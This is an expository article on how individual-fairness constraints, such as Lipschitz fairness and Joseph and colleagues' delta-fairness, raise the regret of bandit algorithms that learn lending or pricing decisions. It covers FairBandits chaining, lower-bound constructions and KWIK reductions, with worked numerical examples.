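# The regret cost of individually fair decisions while the utility of decisions is still being learned

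## Learning from partial feedback, regret, and treating similar people alike

Banks, shops and employers use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, what price a customer pays or whom to interview. Such an algorithm often starts without information about which decisions are profitable and learns from the results of its earlier decisions. Individual fairness is the principle that people who are similar in the respects that matter for a decision should be treated similarly. A decision-maker that already knows which decisions are profitable can usually find the most profitable way to follow this principle by solving an optimisation problem. Following it while still learning is harder, because learning requires trying different decisions on people, and those who arrive early may be treated differently from similar people who arrive later.

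The mathematics for this comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the subject to a 1933 article by William Thompson, who worried that it was cruel to run a medical trial without shifting patients towards the drug that appears to work better. The theory measures how much a learner loses because of what it doesn't know. Researchers in fair learning study how much larger that loss becomes when every decision must also be fair.

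### A lender that learns by lending

A bank enters a new market, where loan applicants arrive one at a time. The bank sees some features of each applicant, such as age and income, which make up the context c. It then takes a decision x between 0 and 1, the size of the loan as a share of the largest loan it offers, with x = 0 meaning refusal. Later it finds out how the loan went.

Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, give this lender a simple payoff. A loan of size x costs the bank x if the borrower defaults and earns it βx in interest if the borrower repays. When a borrower defaults with probability p, the bank's expected payoff, or mean utility, is

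x · (β − p(1 + β)).

With β = 0.10, the bracket is positive when p is below about 9.1%. If p does not depend on loan size, the bank should therefore lend the full amount to every type of applicant below this threshold and nothing to the rest. Gupta and Kamble also allow p to vary with loan size, in which case an intermediate amount can be best.

The bank does not know p, the rule that gives the distribution of the payoff for each context and each decision. This rule is the utility model, and the bank has to infer it from outcomes. It sees only the outcome of the decision it took. This is called bandit feedback. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts it with the case of an investor who buys one stock each morning and can see in the evening what every other stock would have earned. Some problems lie in between. For example, a shop that sells an item at $10 learns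 that the customer would also have paid $5, but not whether the customer would have paid $11. Lending has one-sided feedback, a form of bandit feedback in which an outcome appears only after a positive decision, since a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

The basic theory assumes that contexts come independently from one fixed distribution, that the utility model stays the same throughout, and that today's decision changes neither who applies tomorrow nor how well they can repay. A real bank would meet these assumptions only roughly.

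### Regret and its benchmarks

Let T, the horizon, be the number of decisions that the learner will make. Its regret is the total utility of a benchmark that knows the utility model, minus the learner's own total. If the benchmark earns U* per decision on average and the learner's decision at time t has mean utility u(t), then

R(T) = T · U* − (u(1) + u(2) + … + u(T)).

The decisions depend on chance outcomes, so theorems usually concern the expected value of R(T).

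Under a fairness constraint, regret can be measured against the best decision rule overall (the unconstrained benchmark) or the best rule that satisfies the constraint (the fair benchmark). Over T steps, the two measures differ by T times the gap between the benchmarks. If that gap is positive, a learner that obeys the constraint at every step falls behind the unconstrained benchmark by an amount proportional to T, however quickly it learns. Regret against the fair benchmark excludes this loss and measures only the loss from learning. Some constraints leave the gap at zero but still slow learning, as Joseph, Kearns and colleagues found in *Fairness in Learning* (2016). Others make the gap positive, including the one that Xue, Wang and colleagues study in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026).

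The most important property of regret is how it grows with T. Linear regret grows in proportion to T. A learner that always loses 0.04 per decision has lost 40,000 after a million decisions, and its millionth decision is no better than its first. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision, R(T)/T, tends to zero.

Regret also depends on which utility model is true. A bank that lends everybody the full amount has no regret if everybody repays, but a great deal if nobody does. Theorists therefore usually judge an algorithm by its regret on the model where it does worst. The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve. Establishing it takes two proofs. The upper bound gives an algorithm whose regret never exceeds some rate, and the lower bound shows that every algorithm has regret of at least that rate on some model.

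### Why a learner must experiment

Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the dilemma with a machine that has two levers. After five pulls each, the left lever has paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars, and the right lever 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The averages are $4 and $2, and ten pulls remain. The left lever looks better so far, but five pulls are few, and a player who abandons the right lever now will never find out whether its low average was just bad luck. Each further pull of the right lever will probably earn less than a pull of the left, but it will give the player more information.

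A learner that always takes the decision that currently looks best can keep repeating an early mistake. With one-sided feedback, this danger is greater when the mistake is pessimistic. A bank that wrongly believes a type of applicant is safe will lend, see defaults and correct itself, but if it wrongly believes a type is risky, it will refuse those applicants, get no evidence that it was wrong, and go on refusing.

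A crude way to find the best option is to try each one a fixed number of times, then keep choosing the one with the highest average reward. For a horizon T and a small number of options, Slivkins shows that the best length for the trial phase is of order T^(2/3), and that regret is then of the same order, up to a logarithmic factor. The method is inefficient because, during the trial phase, it tries hopeless options as often as promising ones.

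With two options, the careful method alternates between them and keeps a confidence interval around each option's average, with half-width √(2 log T / n) after n tries. It drops the option with the lower average as soon as the two intervals no longer overlap. If they still overlap after t rounds, the true difference between the options is at most of order √(log T / t), so the regret over those t rounds is at most of order √(t log T). Once the worse option is dropped, the regret stops growing. Since t cannot exceed T, the total regret is at most of order √(T log T).

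### The usual rates without fairness

More refined algorithms remove the logarithm. For options with yes-or-no outcomes, Lattimore and Szepesvári report that some algorithms have worst-case regret of order √T and that none has regret of a lower order, so √T is the minimax rate. Xue and colleagues give the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for the contextual problem in which each option's payoff is a linear function of the person's features.

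Regret is largest when the options are almost equally good. When they differ clearly, it grows only like log T. The blog post *Bandit theory part I* (2016) gives the constants for UCB, a well-known algorithm that always takes the option with the highest upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and an option is worse than the best one by Δ. After 8 log T / Δ² tries, the half-width of its interval has shrunk to Δ/2. With high probability, the upper end then lies below the mean of the best option, and the algorithm stops choosing the worse one. Each try loses Δ on average, so the total loss is at most about 8 log T / Δ.

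With T = 1,000,000, log T is 13.8 (logarithms here are natural). A gap of 0.5 adds at most about 220 to total regret, and a gap of 0.1 at most about 1,100. For a gap of 0.01, the formula gives 1.1 million tries, more than the horizon allows, so the learner may never tell the options apart. But it can lose at most 0.01 per decision, or 10,000 in total. The two limits, 8 log T / Δ and Δ · T, are equal at a gap of about 0.0105, where each is roughly 10,500. That figure is √(8 T log T), and Slivkins uses the same balancing argument as a second way to derive the worst-case rate. These figures are upper bounds, and actual regret can be much lower.

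The table leaves out the constants, which can easily amount to a factor of ten or more.

| Growth of regret | Value at T = 1,000,000 | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| log T | 13.8 | 0.000014 |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| T | 1,000,000 | 1 |

An unknown horizon T is seldom a serious problem in ordinary bandits. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, generic methods can almost always convert an algorithm that needs to know T into one that does not, at a small loss. Fairness constraints can interfere with this conversion too.

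### Telling two utility models apart

How long a learner must experiment depends on how much each observation reveals. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take two candidate models, A and B, and suppose that A is true. Each outcome is evidence for one model or the other, and its strength is the logarithm of how many times more probable the outcome is under A than under B. The KL divergence is the average strength of one observation:

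KL(A, B) = Σ p_A(u) · log( p_A(u) / p_B(u) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes u, and p_A(u) and p_B(u) are their probabilities under the two models. It is zero when the models predict exactly the same outcomes, and then no amount of data can separate them.

Suppose a success has probability 3/4 under A and 1/4 under B. A success adds log 3, about 1.10, to the evidence for A, and a failure subtracts the same amount. If A is true, one observation adds 0.75 · 1.10 − 0.25 · 1.10, or about 0.55, on average. Evidence from independent observations adds up, so the learner needs about 25 observations to reach 13.8, the logarithm of a million.

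Odds of a million to one are a sensible target when the horizon T is a million decisions. A learner that commits to the wrong model can lose utility on every remaining decision, up to T times. If the chance of that error is about 1/T, the expected loss stays bounded by a constant however long the horizon. Odds of T to one require log T of evidence, and the number of observations needed to collect it is roughly log T divided by the KL divergence. When each of those observations adds a fixed amount of regret, the total is of order log T.

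### Individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition

Nothing so far limits how differently the learner may treat two people. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011; conference version 2012) gives the best-known formal limit. It treats a decision rule as a map from each person to probabilities over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of approval. It assumes a similarity metric, a function d that gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand. The rule is fair if the outcome probabilities of any two people differ by no more than the distance between them. For example, two applicants at distance 0.05 may have chances of approval of 70% and 74%, but not 70% and 80%.

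Later work on learning mostly writes this as a condition on a rule φ that assigns a decision to each context:

|φ(c) − φ(c′)| ≤ K · d(c, c′) for all contexts c and c′.

Such a function is called Lipschitz, hence the name Lipschitz fairness. The decision φ(c) may be a probability of approval, the size of a loan or a price. The constant K sets how strict the condition is. With K = 0 everybody gets the same decision. With a very large K the condition barely restricts decisions, except between people at distance zero, who must always get the same one.

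The condition does not refer to merit, and more than one rule can satisfy it. Dwork and colleagues note that one advertiser may want to reach people with poor credit and another people with good credit, and both can satisfy the condition under the same metric. The decision-maker chooses the rule that maximises its own utility subject to the condition. When the utilities are known and the set of people is finite, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A fair rule always exists, because treating everyone alike satisfies the condition under any metric.

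An example from Gupta and Kamble shows how much the constraint can reduce earnings even when there is nothing to learn. One applicant in twelve is of a type on which the bank loses x on average when it lends x, and the rest are of a type on which it earns 1.2x. Without the constraint, the bank lends 0 to the losing type and 1 to the profitable one, and earns 1.10 per applicant. The distance between the types is 1 and K = 0.5, so under the constraint the two loans may differ by at most 0.5. The bank then does best by lending 1 to the profitable type and 0.5 to the losing one, which earns it about 1.058 per applicant. Over a million applicants, it earns about 42,000 less under the fair benchmark than under the unconstrained one.

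The framework's weak point is its similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric's availability "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". In their view, it should ideally capture who is truly similar to whom, but in practice it will be society's best current approximation, made public and open to revision. They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Credit scores and the formulas some colleges use to combine grades with test scores already act as rough metrics, though a credit score looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity. Gupta and Kamble note that a designer would have to decide which attributes count and how much weight each one gets. Apparently harmless attributes such as education, postal code or taste in music can correlate with membership of a protected group. A theorem about Lipschitz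 fairness takes the metric d as given, so the value of its guarantee depends on how good d is.

Group fairness instead compares whole groups, for example by requiring a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each ethnic group. Dwork and colleagues object that a firm can meet such a requirement and still treat individuals unfairly, for instance by deliberately selecting unqualified members of a minority to justify discriminating against that minority later.

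### An example with two models

A small example, one member of a family that Gupta and Kamble constructed, makes it possible to compare different fairness rules on the same ground. There is only one type of person, so everyone is at distance zero from everyone else and the choice of metric and of K makes no difference. The learner takes a decision x between 0 and 1 for each person, where a higher x is better for the person, and receives +1 or −1. It knows that one of two utility models is true:

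- Under model A, +1 has probability (1 + x)/2. The mean utility is x, and the best decision is 1.
- Under model B, +1 has probability (1 − x)/2. The mean utility is −x, and the best decision is 0.

High decisions are thus either the best or the worst the learner can make, and they are also the most informative. The KL divergence between the models at decision x is x · log((1 + x)/(1 − x)), which is close to 2x² when x is small, so halving a small decision makes learning about four times slower.

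| Decision x | Chance of +1 under A | Chance of +1 under B | KL divergence | Observations for odds of a million to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | no number suffices |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.0002 | about 69,000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.020 | about 690 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.55 | about 25 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | infinite | 1 |

At x = 0 the learner still receives +1 or −1, but each has probability 1/2 under both models, so the outcome does not help tell the models apart. In this respect the decision is like refusing a loan.

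A learner with no fairness constraint should start with x = 1. The outcome is always +1 under model A and always −1 under model B, so the learner knows the model after one decision. If the outcome is +1, it keeps choosing 1 and has no regret. If the outcome is −1, it chooses 0 from then on, which matches the benchmark, so its total regret is 1. Its regret is therefore at most 1, however many decisions it makes.

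This does not contradict the minimax rate of √T, which holds for problems where the options may differ by arbitrarily small amounts and the outcome of one option carries no information about another. Here the learner knows that only two models are possible, and the outcome of one decision gives information about all the others. Lattimore and Szepesvári call such problems structured and note that this structure can greatly change how hard learning is. The example is very easy by the standards of the field, so any regret above 1 that a fair learner incurs on it is due to the fairness rule.

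The easy solution depends on a reversal. If model B is true, the first person receives decision 1 and everyone after that receives 0, although the learner can observe no difference between them.

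## 2016: never favouring the worse candidate among a fixed set of options

The first work on fairness in bandits dealt with a different kind of unequal treatment, between people who compete for the same thing at the same time. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, credit it to Matthew Joseph, Michael Kearns, Jamie Morgenstern and Aaron Roth, then all at the University of Pennsylvania. In a May 2016 blog post announcing their paper, Joseph and colleagues describe a loan officer who receives one application a day from each of several populations, decides who gets a loan, and sees only how that loan turns out.

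In the simplest version of the problem, the officer has sorted applicants into k classes and cannot tell the members of a class apart. Each class is one option. Option j has a fixed mean payoff μ_j between 0 and 1, which the officer does not know. In each round the officer chooses exactly one option. Joseph and colleagues also cover candidates with individual profiles, using learning methods that can output "I don't know", but fairness increases regret even without profiles.

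### The definition of δ-fairness

Let q_j(t) be the probability with which the learner chooses option j in round t, given everything it has observed so far. The learner is δ-fair if, whatever the payoff distributions of the k options, the following condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all rounds t up to the horizon T and all pairs of options i and j at once:

q_i(t) > q_j(t) only if μ_i > μ_j.

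So an option may have a higher chance of being chosen than another only if its mean payoff is higher, and two options with the same mean must have the same chance. The small number δ allows for the occasional case in which random payoffs mislead even a careful learner.

The condition applies to each option's chance of being chosen, so a lender that tosses a coin between two equally good applicants treats both fairly, although only one gets the loan. It depends on the options' true means, which the learner can only estimate. If one class has the better repayment record so far purely by luck, a lender that prefers it breaks the rule.

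The rule never requires the learner to prefer anyone, so a learner that chooses uniformly at random among all k options forever is perfectly fair, though it earns very little reward. For this reason, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, call the rule "weakly meritocratic" and describe it as a minimal guarantee. They apply it in every round because they see no clear way to allow a small fraction of unfair rounds without permitting discrimination against a correspondingly small population.

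The rule compares only options available in the same round, so a learner can change its selection probabilities from one round to the next. A class that had a good chance of a loan in January may have none in March, provided the classes preferred to it then are better.

### Why the rule looked free

A lender that already knows every μ_j will choose the best option, or choose at random among the best if several tie. This most profitable policy never gives a worse option a higher chance than a better one, so it satisfies the rule. The fair and unconstrained benchmarks are therefore the same, though they can differ under Lipschitz fairness.

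No one has to design a similarity metric either. Options differ only by their expected payoffs, which the lender cares about anyway. But the lender does not know these payoffs at the start and, as Roth put it in the blog post, "we don't live in the limit". Joseph and colleagues argue that a rule can agree with the best policy and still make that policy harder to learn.

Ordinary learning algorithms break the rule. UCB, for example, puts all its probability on one option in each round, so when it picks one of two options with the same mean, it treats equals unequally. This doesn't add to its regret, because the two options are equally good. The follow-up paper on infinite and contextual bandits reports a simulation of UCB that counts the people passed over for someone less qualified. The share of unfair rounds shrinks towards zero as an algorithm of this kind learns, but the number of people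 it has mistreated can still become large.

### FairBandits, step by step

For two options, the careful method described earlier, which alternates between them until their confidence intervals no longer overlap, is nearly fair. It becomes δ-fair if the learner tosses a coin in each round instead of alternating and makes the intervals wide enough. Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* that two options are a special case because learning that one is worse settles the whole ranking. With three or more, the learner can know that an option isn't the best without knowing how it compares with the rest.

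The algorithm that Joseph and colleagues propose for any number of options, FairBandits, works as follows:

1. Start with all k options active. Each has the interval from 0 to 1.
2. In each round, find the active option whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. Link every two active options whose intervals overlap. Options that connect through a series of links, however long, form a chain.
4. Keep the chain that contains the option found in step 2 and drop all other options for good.
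5. Choose one of the remaining options at random, with the same probability for each.
6. Observe the payoff, update the average and the interval of the chosen option, and go back to step 2.

After round t, the interval of an option that the learner has just chosen for the n-th time extends on either side of its average by

√( ln( (π(t + 1))² / (3δ) ) / (2n) ),

where π is the usual 3.14. With this width, the probability that any interval ever misses the true mean, in any round, is at most δ. The price is that the intervals stay wide for a long time. With δ = 0.05, an option that the learner has chosen 100 times in 1,000 rounds still has an interval of about 0.30 on either side of its average.

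### Why overlap with the top option is not enough

It is not enough to give equal chances to the top option and every option whose interval overlaps with the top option's interval. The table shows why, using invented intervals for five options.

| Option | Interval | Overlaps with | Chance if only overlap with A counts | Chance under FairBandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 to 0.78 | B | 50% | 25% |
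| B | 0.55 to 0.66 | A, C | 50% | 25% |
| C | 0.48 to 0.57 | B, D | 0 | 25% |
| D | 0.40 to 0.50 | C | 0 | 25% |
| E | 0.20 to 0.32 | none | 0 | 0 |

A's interval has the highest upper end, and only B's overlaps with it. If the learner tosses a coin between A and B, C has no chance of being chosen. But B and C might both have a mean of 0.56, in which case the learner favours B over an equal. To be safe, C needs the same chance as B. D likewise needs the same chance as C, since both might have a mean of 0.49. A cannot have a higher chance than B, since both might have a mean of 0.64. All four must therefore have the same chance.

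The learner can be confident that A is better than D, because the lowest plausible value for A is 0.62 and the highest for D is 0.50. It still has to treat them alike, because it can't yet rule out a tie between A and B, B and C, or C and D. Suppose the true means are the midpoints of the intervals, 0.70, 0.605, 0.525 and 0.45. Choosing uniformly among the four then earns 0.57 per round on average, 0.13 less than always choosing A. The unfair coin toss between A and B would lose less than 0.05.

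When one link breaks, several options can drop out at once. If more data narrow B's interval to 0.57–0.64 and C's to 0.49–0.56, the two intervals no longer overlap. C and D then drop out together, even if the learner has gathered no new evidence about D.

To prove that FairBandits is δ-fair, assume that every interval contains its true mean, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The chained intervals cover an unbroken stretch of values up to the highest upper end. The interval of any option outside the chain lies entirely below that stretch, so the option's mean is lower than every mean in the chain, and the learner may exclude it. Options inside the chain are equally likely to be chosen, so none is favoured over another.

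### The regret of FairBandits

Joseph and colleagues prove that if δ < 1/√T, FairBandits has regret

R(T) = O( √( k³ · T · ln(Tk/δ) ) ),

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The factor k³ comes from two separate effects. After t rounds, the learner has tried each active option about t/k times, so, leaving out logarithms, the intervals are about √(k/t) wide. A chain links up to k of them end to end, so the worst active option can lie below the best by up to k such widths. The loss in round t is therefore at most about k · √(k/t), or √(k³/t). Adding this up over T rounds gives √(k³T). The condition on δ takes care of the unlucky case in which some interval misses its true mean. The learner might then lose up to T in total, but this happens so rarely that it adds less than about √T to the expected regret.

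In a November 2016 talk on the paper, Joseph and colleagues compared this rate with the ordinary one, which is of order √(kT), again ignoring logarithms. With ten options and a million decisions, √(kT) is about 3,200 and √(k³T) is about 32,000. To reach the same average loss per decision, the fair learner needs about k² times as many decisions, or a hundred times as many for ten options.

Both rates grow like √T, so fairness here changes how regret depends on the number of options, k, but not how it depends on the horizon, T. Joseph and colleagues note that regret could grow logarithmically in T if one assumed a minimum gap between the options, as in ordinary bandits. They leave out such assumptions because the effect of fairness is on the dependence on k.

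### Why no fair algorithm can avoid the k³

Joseph and colleagues show that no cleverer fair algorithm could avoid most of chaining's regret. They construct a probability distribution over problems with k options on which every δ-fair algorithm (for δ below 1/8) has constant regret per round for at least order k³ · ln(1/δ) rounds. Without the fairness rule, some algorithms' average regret starts to fall after order k rounds. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, that is 1,000 rounds against 10 for k = 10, and a million against 100 for k = 100.

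In the construction, every payoff is 0 or 1. The mean of option i is either 1/3 + i/(3k) or 1/3 + (i + 1)/(3k), with probability one half each, independently of the other options. For k = 10, each option's two possible means differ by 1/30. Option 1 has a mean of 0.367 or 0.400, option 2 a mean of 0.400 or 0.433, and so on up to option 10, with 0.667 or 0.700. Neighbouring options i and i + 1 have the same mean with probability 1/4, when option i takes the higher of its two values and option i + 1 takes the lower.

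In the conference version of the paper, Joseph and colleagues call this the "worst of both worlds" for a fair algorithm. Neighbouring options are so close that the chain takes a long time to break, but the options at its two ends are so far apart that treating all options alike causes high regret. With ten options, choosing uniformly loses between 0.12 and 0.18 per round, depending on which means come up.

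The proof runs in four steps:

1. The learner's observations change the probability that each option has its higher or its lower mean. By Bayes' rule, drawing a fresh set of means from these updated probabilities is statistically the same as having drawn the true means. Joseph and colleagues can therefore ask whether the learner would be unfair to the means that remain plausible, instead of to the true ones.
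2. As long as no option's mean is nearly certain, each of two neighbours has a probability above √δ of having the one value they share. The probability that both have it, and are equal, is then above δ. A learner that gives them different chances at this point takes too great a risk of unfairness. With probability at least one half, it must therefore keep choosing uniformly among all k options until it has nearly settled the mean of at least one of them.
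3. The two possible means of an option differ by only 1/(3k), so settling which is true takes order k² · ln(1/δ) observations of that option.
4. Under uniform choice, each option gets only one round in k. The learner therefore needs order k³ · ln(1/δ) rounds.

For k = 10, a rough calculation puts the regret at about 4,700. Near a mean of one half, the KL divergence between two options that differ by 1/30 is about 0.0022 per observation. With δ = 0.001, the learner needs evidence of about ln(1,000), or 6.9, which takes some 3,100 observations of one option and hence about 31,000 rounds, at a loss of 0.15 per round. Some links can break sooner, because evidence about both neighbours counts, so these figures give only the order of magnitude.

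An unconstrained learner has a much easier task on the same problem because it can drop option 1 as soon as it knows that option 10 is better. Each observation gives about 80 times as much evidence for distinguishing their means, about 0.38 and 0.68, as for distinguishing the means of neighbouring options. The learner may never find out whether options 9 and 10 are equal, but it loses at most 0.067 per round by choosing wrongly between them. A fair learner has to detect differences that hardly matter for profit before it can act on the large ones.

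The argument requires the learner to be fair only on the means that can occur in the construction, so even a learner that knew the construction in advance, but not the actual draw, would face the same delay. A similar calculation with smaller steps between the means explains why the gap persists over longer horizons. If the steps have size s, uniform choice loses about k · s per round, and the chain takes about k/s² rounds to break, so the total loss is about k²/s. Setting s = √(k/T) makes the delay as long as the horizon and gives a loss of order √(k³T), the same rate as FairBandits.

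### Equal treatment of equals already costs as much

The proof never uses the ban on favouring a worse option. It uses only the requirement that two options with equal means have equal chances. Joseph and colleagues point out that all their results, including the lower bounds, still hold under a weaker rule that demands only this:

q_i(t) = q_j(t) whenever μ_i = μ_j.

The weaker rule would allow a learner to prefer a clearly worse applicant, but this freedom does not help it learn, because the delay comes from having to treat equals alike before knowing who they are. The weaker rule is also a special case of the condition that Dwork and colleagues proposed. It applies only to pairs of people at distance zero, where distance is the difference in their expected payoffs.

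### Objections to the rule and later use

*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) still credits the 2016 paper with starting the study of merit-based fairness in bandits. Chaining is also still used. Zhang and Wang apply it to options whose merit varies with the context. They find that the fairness rule raises minimax regret from order log T to order log² T, assuming, among other things, that near-ties are rare.

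The guarantee measures merit only by a candidate's expected payoff to the decision-maker. The follow-up paper on infinite and contextual bandits acknowledges that the rule does not promise to correct past inequities or biased data. If a bank records repayments less accurately for one class than for another, δ-fairness protects the ranking that the distorted records imply. The same paper criticises the 2016 model for assuming that exactly one candidate from each class arrives in every round and that the learner must choose exactly one. A real employer may have ten good applicants or none, and this setup creates unnecessary competition between classes.

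Liu and colleagues object that the rule is too weak. It lets a learner choose at random even when one option is much better than another, and it also lets a learner always choose an option that is only slightly better. They illustrate the second problem with two options. The first always yields a reward of 1, and the second yields 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 0.8. Under δ-fairness, a learner that knows these numbers may choose the first option every time, although the second would yield more in 40% of cases. Liu and colleagues would choose each option with the probability that it turns out best, here 60% and 40%.

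Under this alternative, the best fair policy no longer matches the best unconstrained one. The most profitable policy in the example is always to choose the first option, which earns 1 per round, while a lender that follows the 60–40 split earns 0.92 even when it has nothing left to learn. A learner also cannot meet the standard exactly while it is still estimating the probabilities. Liu and colleagues' algorithm deviates from the standard by a total of at most order (kT)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

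Their example matters most when an option represents a whole class of people. A member of the second class who would have yielded a reward of 2 is never chosen, because the class's average reward is lower. Liu and colleagues note that this objection no longer applies if the learner also has information that removes all uncertainty about each candidate's quality.

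## 2016 to 2026: the same rule when each candidate has a profile

In the general version of their 2016 model, Joseph and colleagues let the lender use the details of each application instead of only sorting applicants into a few classes. In every round, one candidate arrives from each of k populations. The candidate from population j has a profile x_j, or context, which lists features such as income or test scores, and an expected payoff f_j(x_j) between 0 and 1. The lender knows only that the payoff functions f_1 to f_k belong to some class of functions, such as all linear ones. Each population has its own function because the same feature can mean different things in different groups. For example, a test score may predict less about students whose families pay for tutors.

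The fairness rule stays the same, with f_j(x_j) in place of the fixed mean μ_j. The best candidate now changes from round to round, so the lender can no longer permanently drop a population. The guarantees of Joseph and colleagues hold for every sequence of profiles, including one that an adversary picks to make learning hard.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

A fair lender has to know which of its predictions it can trust. Joseph and colleagues therefore connect fairness to an older learning model called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner receives profiles one at a time. For each profile x, it must either predict the expected payoff f(x) or output "I don't know". It sees a possibly noisy outcome only after it outputs "I don't know".

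The learner has to meet two conditions with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the profiles and whichever function in the class is the true one:

- Every prediction lies within ε of f(x).
- The total number of "I don't know" answers never exceeds a fixed number m(ε, δ), the KWIK bound.

If the function being learned were linear in d features and outcomes had no noise, the learner could predict exactly for any profile that is a weighted sum of profiles it had already seen, so it would need to answer "I don't know" at most d times. For noisy outcomes, Joseph and colleagues use an algorithm by Strehl and Littman whose KWIK bound is of order d³/ε⁴, up to logarithms. With five features and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.25 million "I don't know" answers, leaving out constants.

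### From a KWIK learner to a fair lender

Joseph and colleagues turn any KWIK learner into a fair lender as follows:

1. Run one KWIK learner for each of the k populations, all with the same accuracy ε.
2. In each round, give every learner the profile of its population's candidate.
3. If any learner outputs "I don't know", choose uniformly at random among all k candidates.
4. Otherwise, put an interval of ε on either side of each prediction, link overlapping intervals into chains as FairBandits does, and choose uniformly from the chain that contains the highest prediction.
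5. Pass the outcome to the chosen candidate's learner if it had answered "I don't know". Reset every other learner to its state before the round.

The lender is fair because it treats candidates differently only when all k predictions are accurate and the intervals do not overlap. When every learner predicts, the lender's regret is at most about 2kε, the most by which the chosen candidate can be worse than the best one. When some learner does not know, the regret can be as high as 1. That learner gets an outcome only if its candidate receives the loan, which happens one time in k, so each learner can be in this position in about k · m rounds, and all k learners together in about k² · m rounds.

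Lowering ε reduces the first loss but increases the second. For linear payoffs, the best choice of ε gives regret of order T^(4/5) · k^(6/5) · d^(3/5), again up to logarithmic factors, which is sublinear in T and polynomial in the number of features.

The lender does not need to know T in advance. It can run the algorithm for 2 rounds, restart it for 4, then 8 and so on, and divide the allowed failure probability δ among the runs. Restarting does not break the fairness rule, because the rule compares only candidates in the same round, and a lender that has discarded what it learned treats them all alike.

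### From a fair lender back to a KWIK learner

The reverse construction shows that a fair algorithm with low regret can be used to build a KWIK learner. To keep its regret low, the algorithm must eventually favour the better candidate, but to be fair, it may do so only when it is confident which candidate is better, so its choice probabilities show whether it has reached that confidence.

Joseph and colleagues run the fair algorithm on an artificial problem with two candidates. The first has the profile x whose payoff f(x) the KWIK learner must predict. The second is a comparison candidate whose payoff they can set to any multiple of ε/2 from 0 to 1. For each new profile, they compute the choice probabilities at every comparison payoff, without giving the algorithm any feedback.

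If ε = 0.2, the steps are 0.1 apart. Suppose the algorithm favours the new candidate when the comparison candidate's payoff is at most 0.5, gives them equal chances at 0.6, and favours the comparison candidate from 0.7 upwards. Fairness then implies that f(x) lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The KWIK learner predicts 0.5, which is within 0.2 of f(x).

If the algorithm gives equal chances at two or more steps, the KWIK learner outputs "I don't know". It then picks one of two such steps at random, lets the algorithm choose between the candidates, and gives it the outcome. The two steps are at least 0.1 apart, so on average the true payoff differs from the chosen step by at least 0.05. Because the algorithm chooses with equal chances, it loses half of that difference on average. Each "I don't know" therefore adds at least 0.025 to the fair algorithm's expected regret, or ε/8 in general. If the algorithm's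 regret over m rounds is at most R(m), the learner can give m such answers only if m · ε/8 ≤ R(m). With R(m) = c√m, for example, m can be at most 64c²/ε².

The two constructions together mean that a class of payoff functions allows fast fair learning only if its KWIK bound is small. Researchers had already worked out these bounds for many classes, and some are enormous.

### Conjunctions: an exponential gap

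Suppose each profile consists of d yes/no features and payoffs have no noise. A candidate's payoff is 1 if they have every feature on some unknown list and 0 otherwise. This kind of function is called a conjunction. For example, a borrower might repay if and only if they finished college, have a clean driving record and have never defaulted.

Without the fairness rule, this problem is easy. The lender starts with a list of all d features for each population and counts a candidate as safe only if they have every feature on the list. If no candidate counts as safe, it chooses at random. Whenever a borrower repays unexpectedly, it deletes every feature the borrower lacked from the list. Each unexpected repayment removes at least one feature, so each population can have at most d of them. Joseph and colleagues show that total regret is at most k²d, however long the horizon. The algorithm is unfair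 because it favours candidates it already knows to be safe over others who would repay just as reliably.

A fair learner cannot do this. Joseph and colleagues use a result from Lihong Li's 2009 thesis, which shows that every KWIK learner must answer "I don't know" to every profile in some sequence of 2^d − 1 profiles. One such sequence starts with the profile that has no features, then goes through those with one, then two, and so on, and every outcome is 0. When a new profile arrives, the true list may consist of exactly its features, which would make the payoff 1. No earlier outcome rules this out, because no earlier profile contained all those features. The list may also contain all d features, which would make the payoff 0.

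A fair lender must toss a coin between such a candidate and one who is certain to repay, because the two might be equally good. It must do the same if the other candidate is certain to default. In one of these two cases, the toss loses half a unit on average, so the lender loses a quarter per round if the cases are equally common. Joseph and colleagues prove that for δ below 1/(2T) and horizons up to 2^(d−1), every fair algorithm has worst-case regret of at least T/4. With 20 features and two populations, that is about 131,000 over 524,288 decisions, compared with at most 80 for the unfair algorithm.

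### Linear payoffs: any number of candidates, even infinitely many

Joseph and colleagues soon improved their rate for linear payoffs in a follow-up paper on infinite and contextual bandits, where they no longer divide candidates into populations. Up to k candidates arrive in each round, and a single linear function of d features determines every candidate's payoff. The algorithm estimates this function by regression, computes an interval for each candidate's payoff, and chains the intervals as before. In each round, an ordinary optimistic learner loses at most about the width of the chosen candidate's interval, and over T rounds these widths add up to order d√T. A fair learner can lose as much as the combined widths of a whole chain of intervals, so its regret is of order dk√T, up to logarithmic factors.

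A function that represents k separate populations in this form has dk features, so the regret is of order dk²√T. With ten populations and ten features, this bound falls below the trivial value T after about a million decisions, while the older bound does so only after about a billion.

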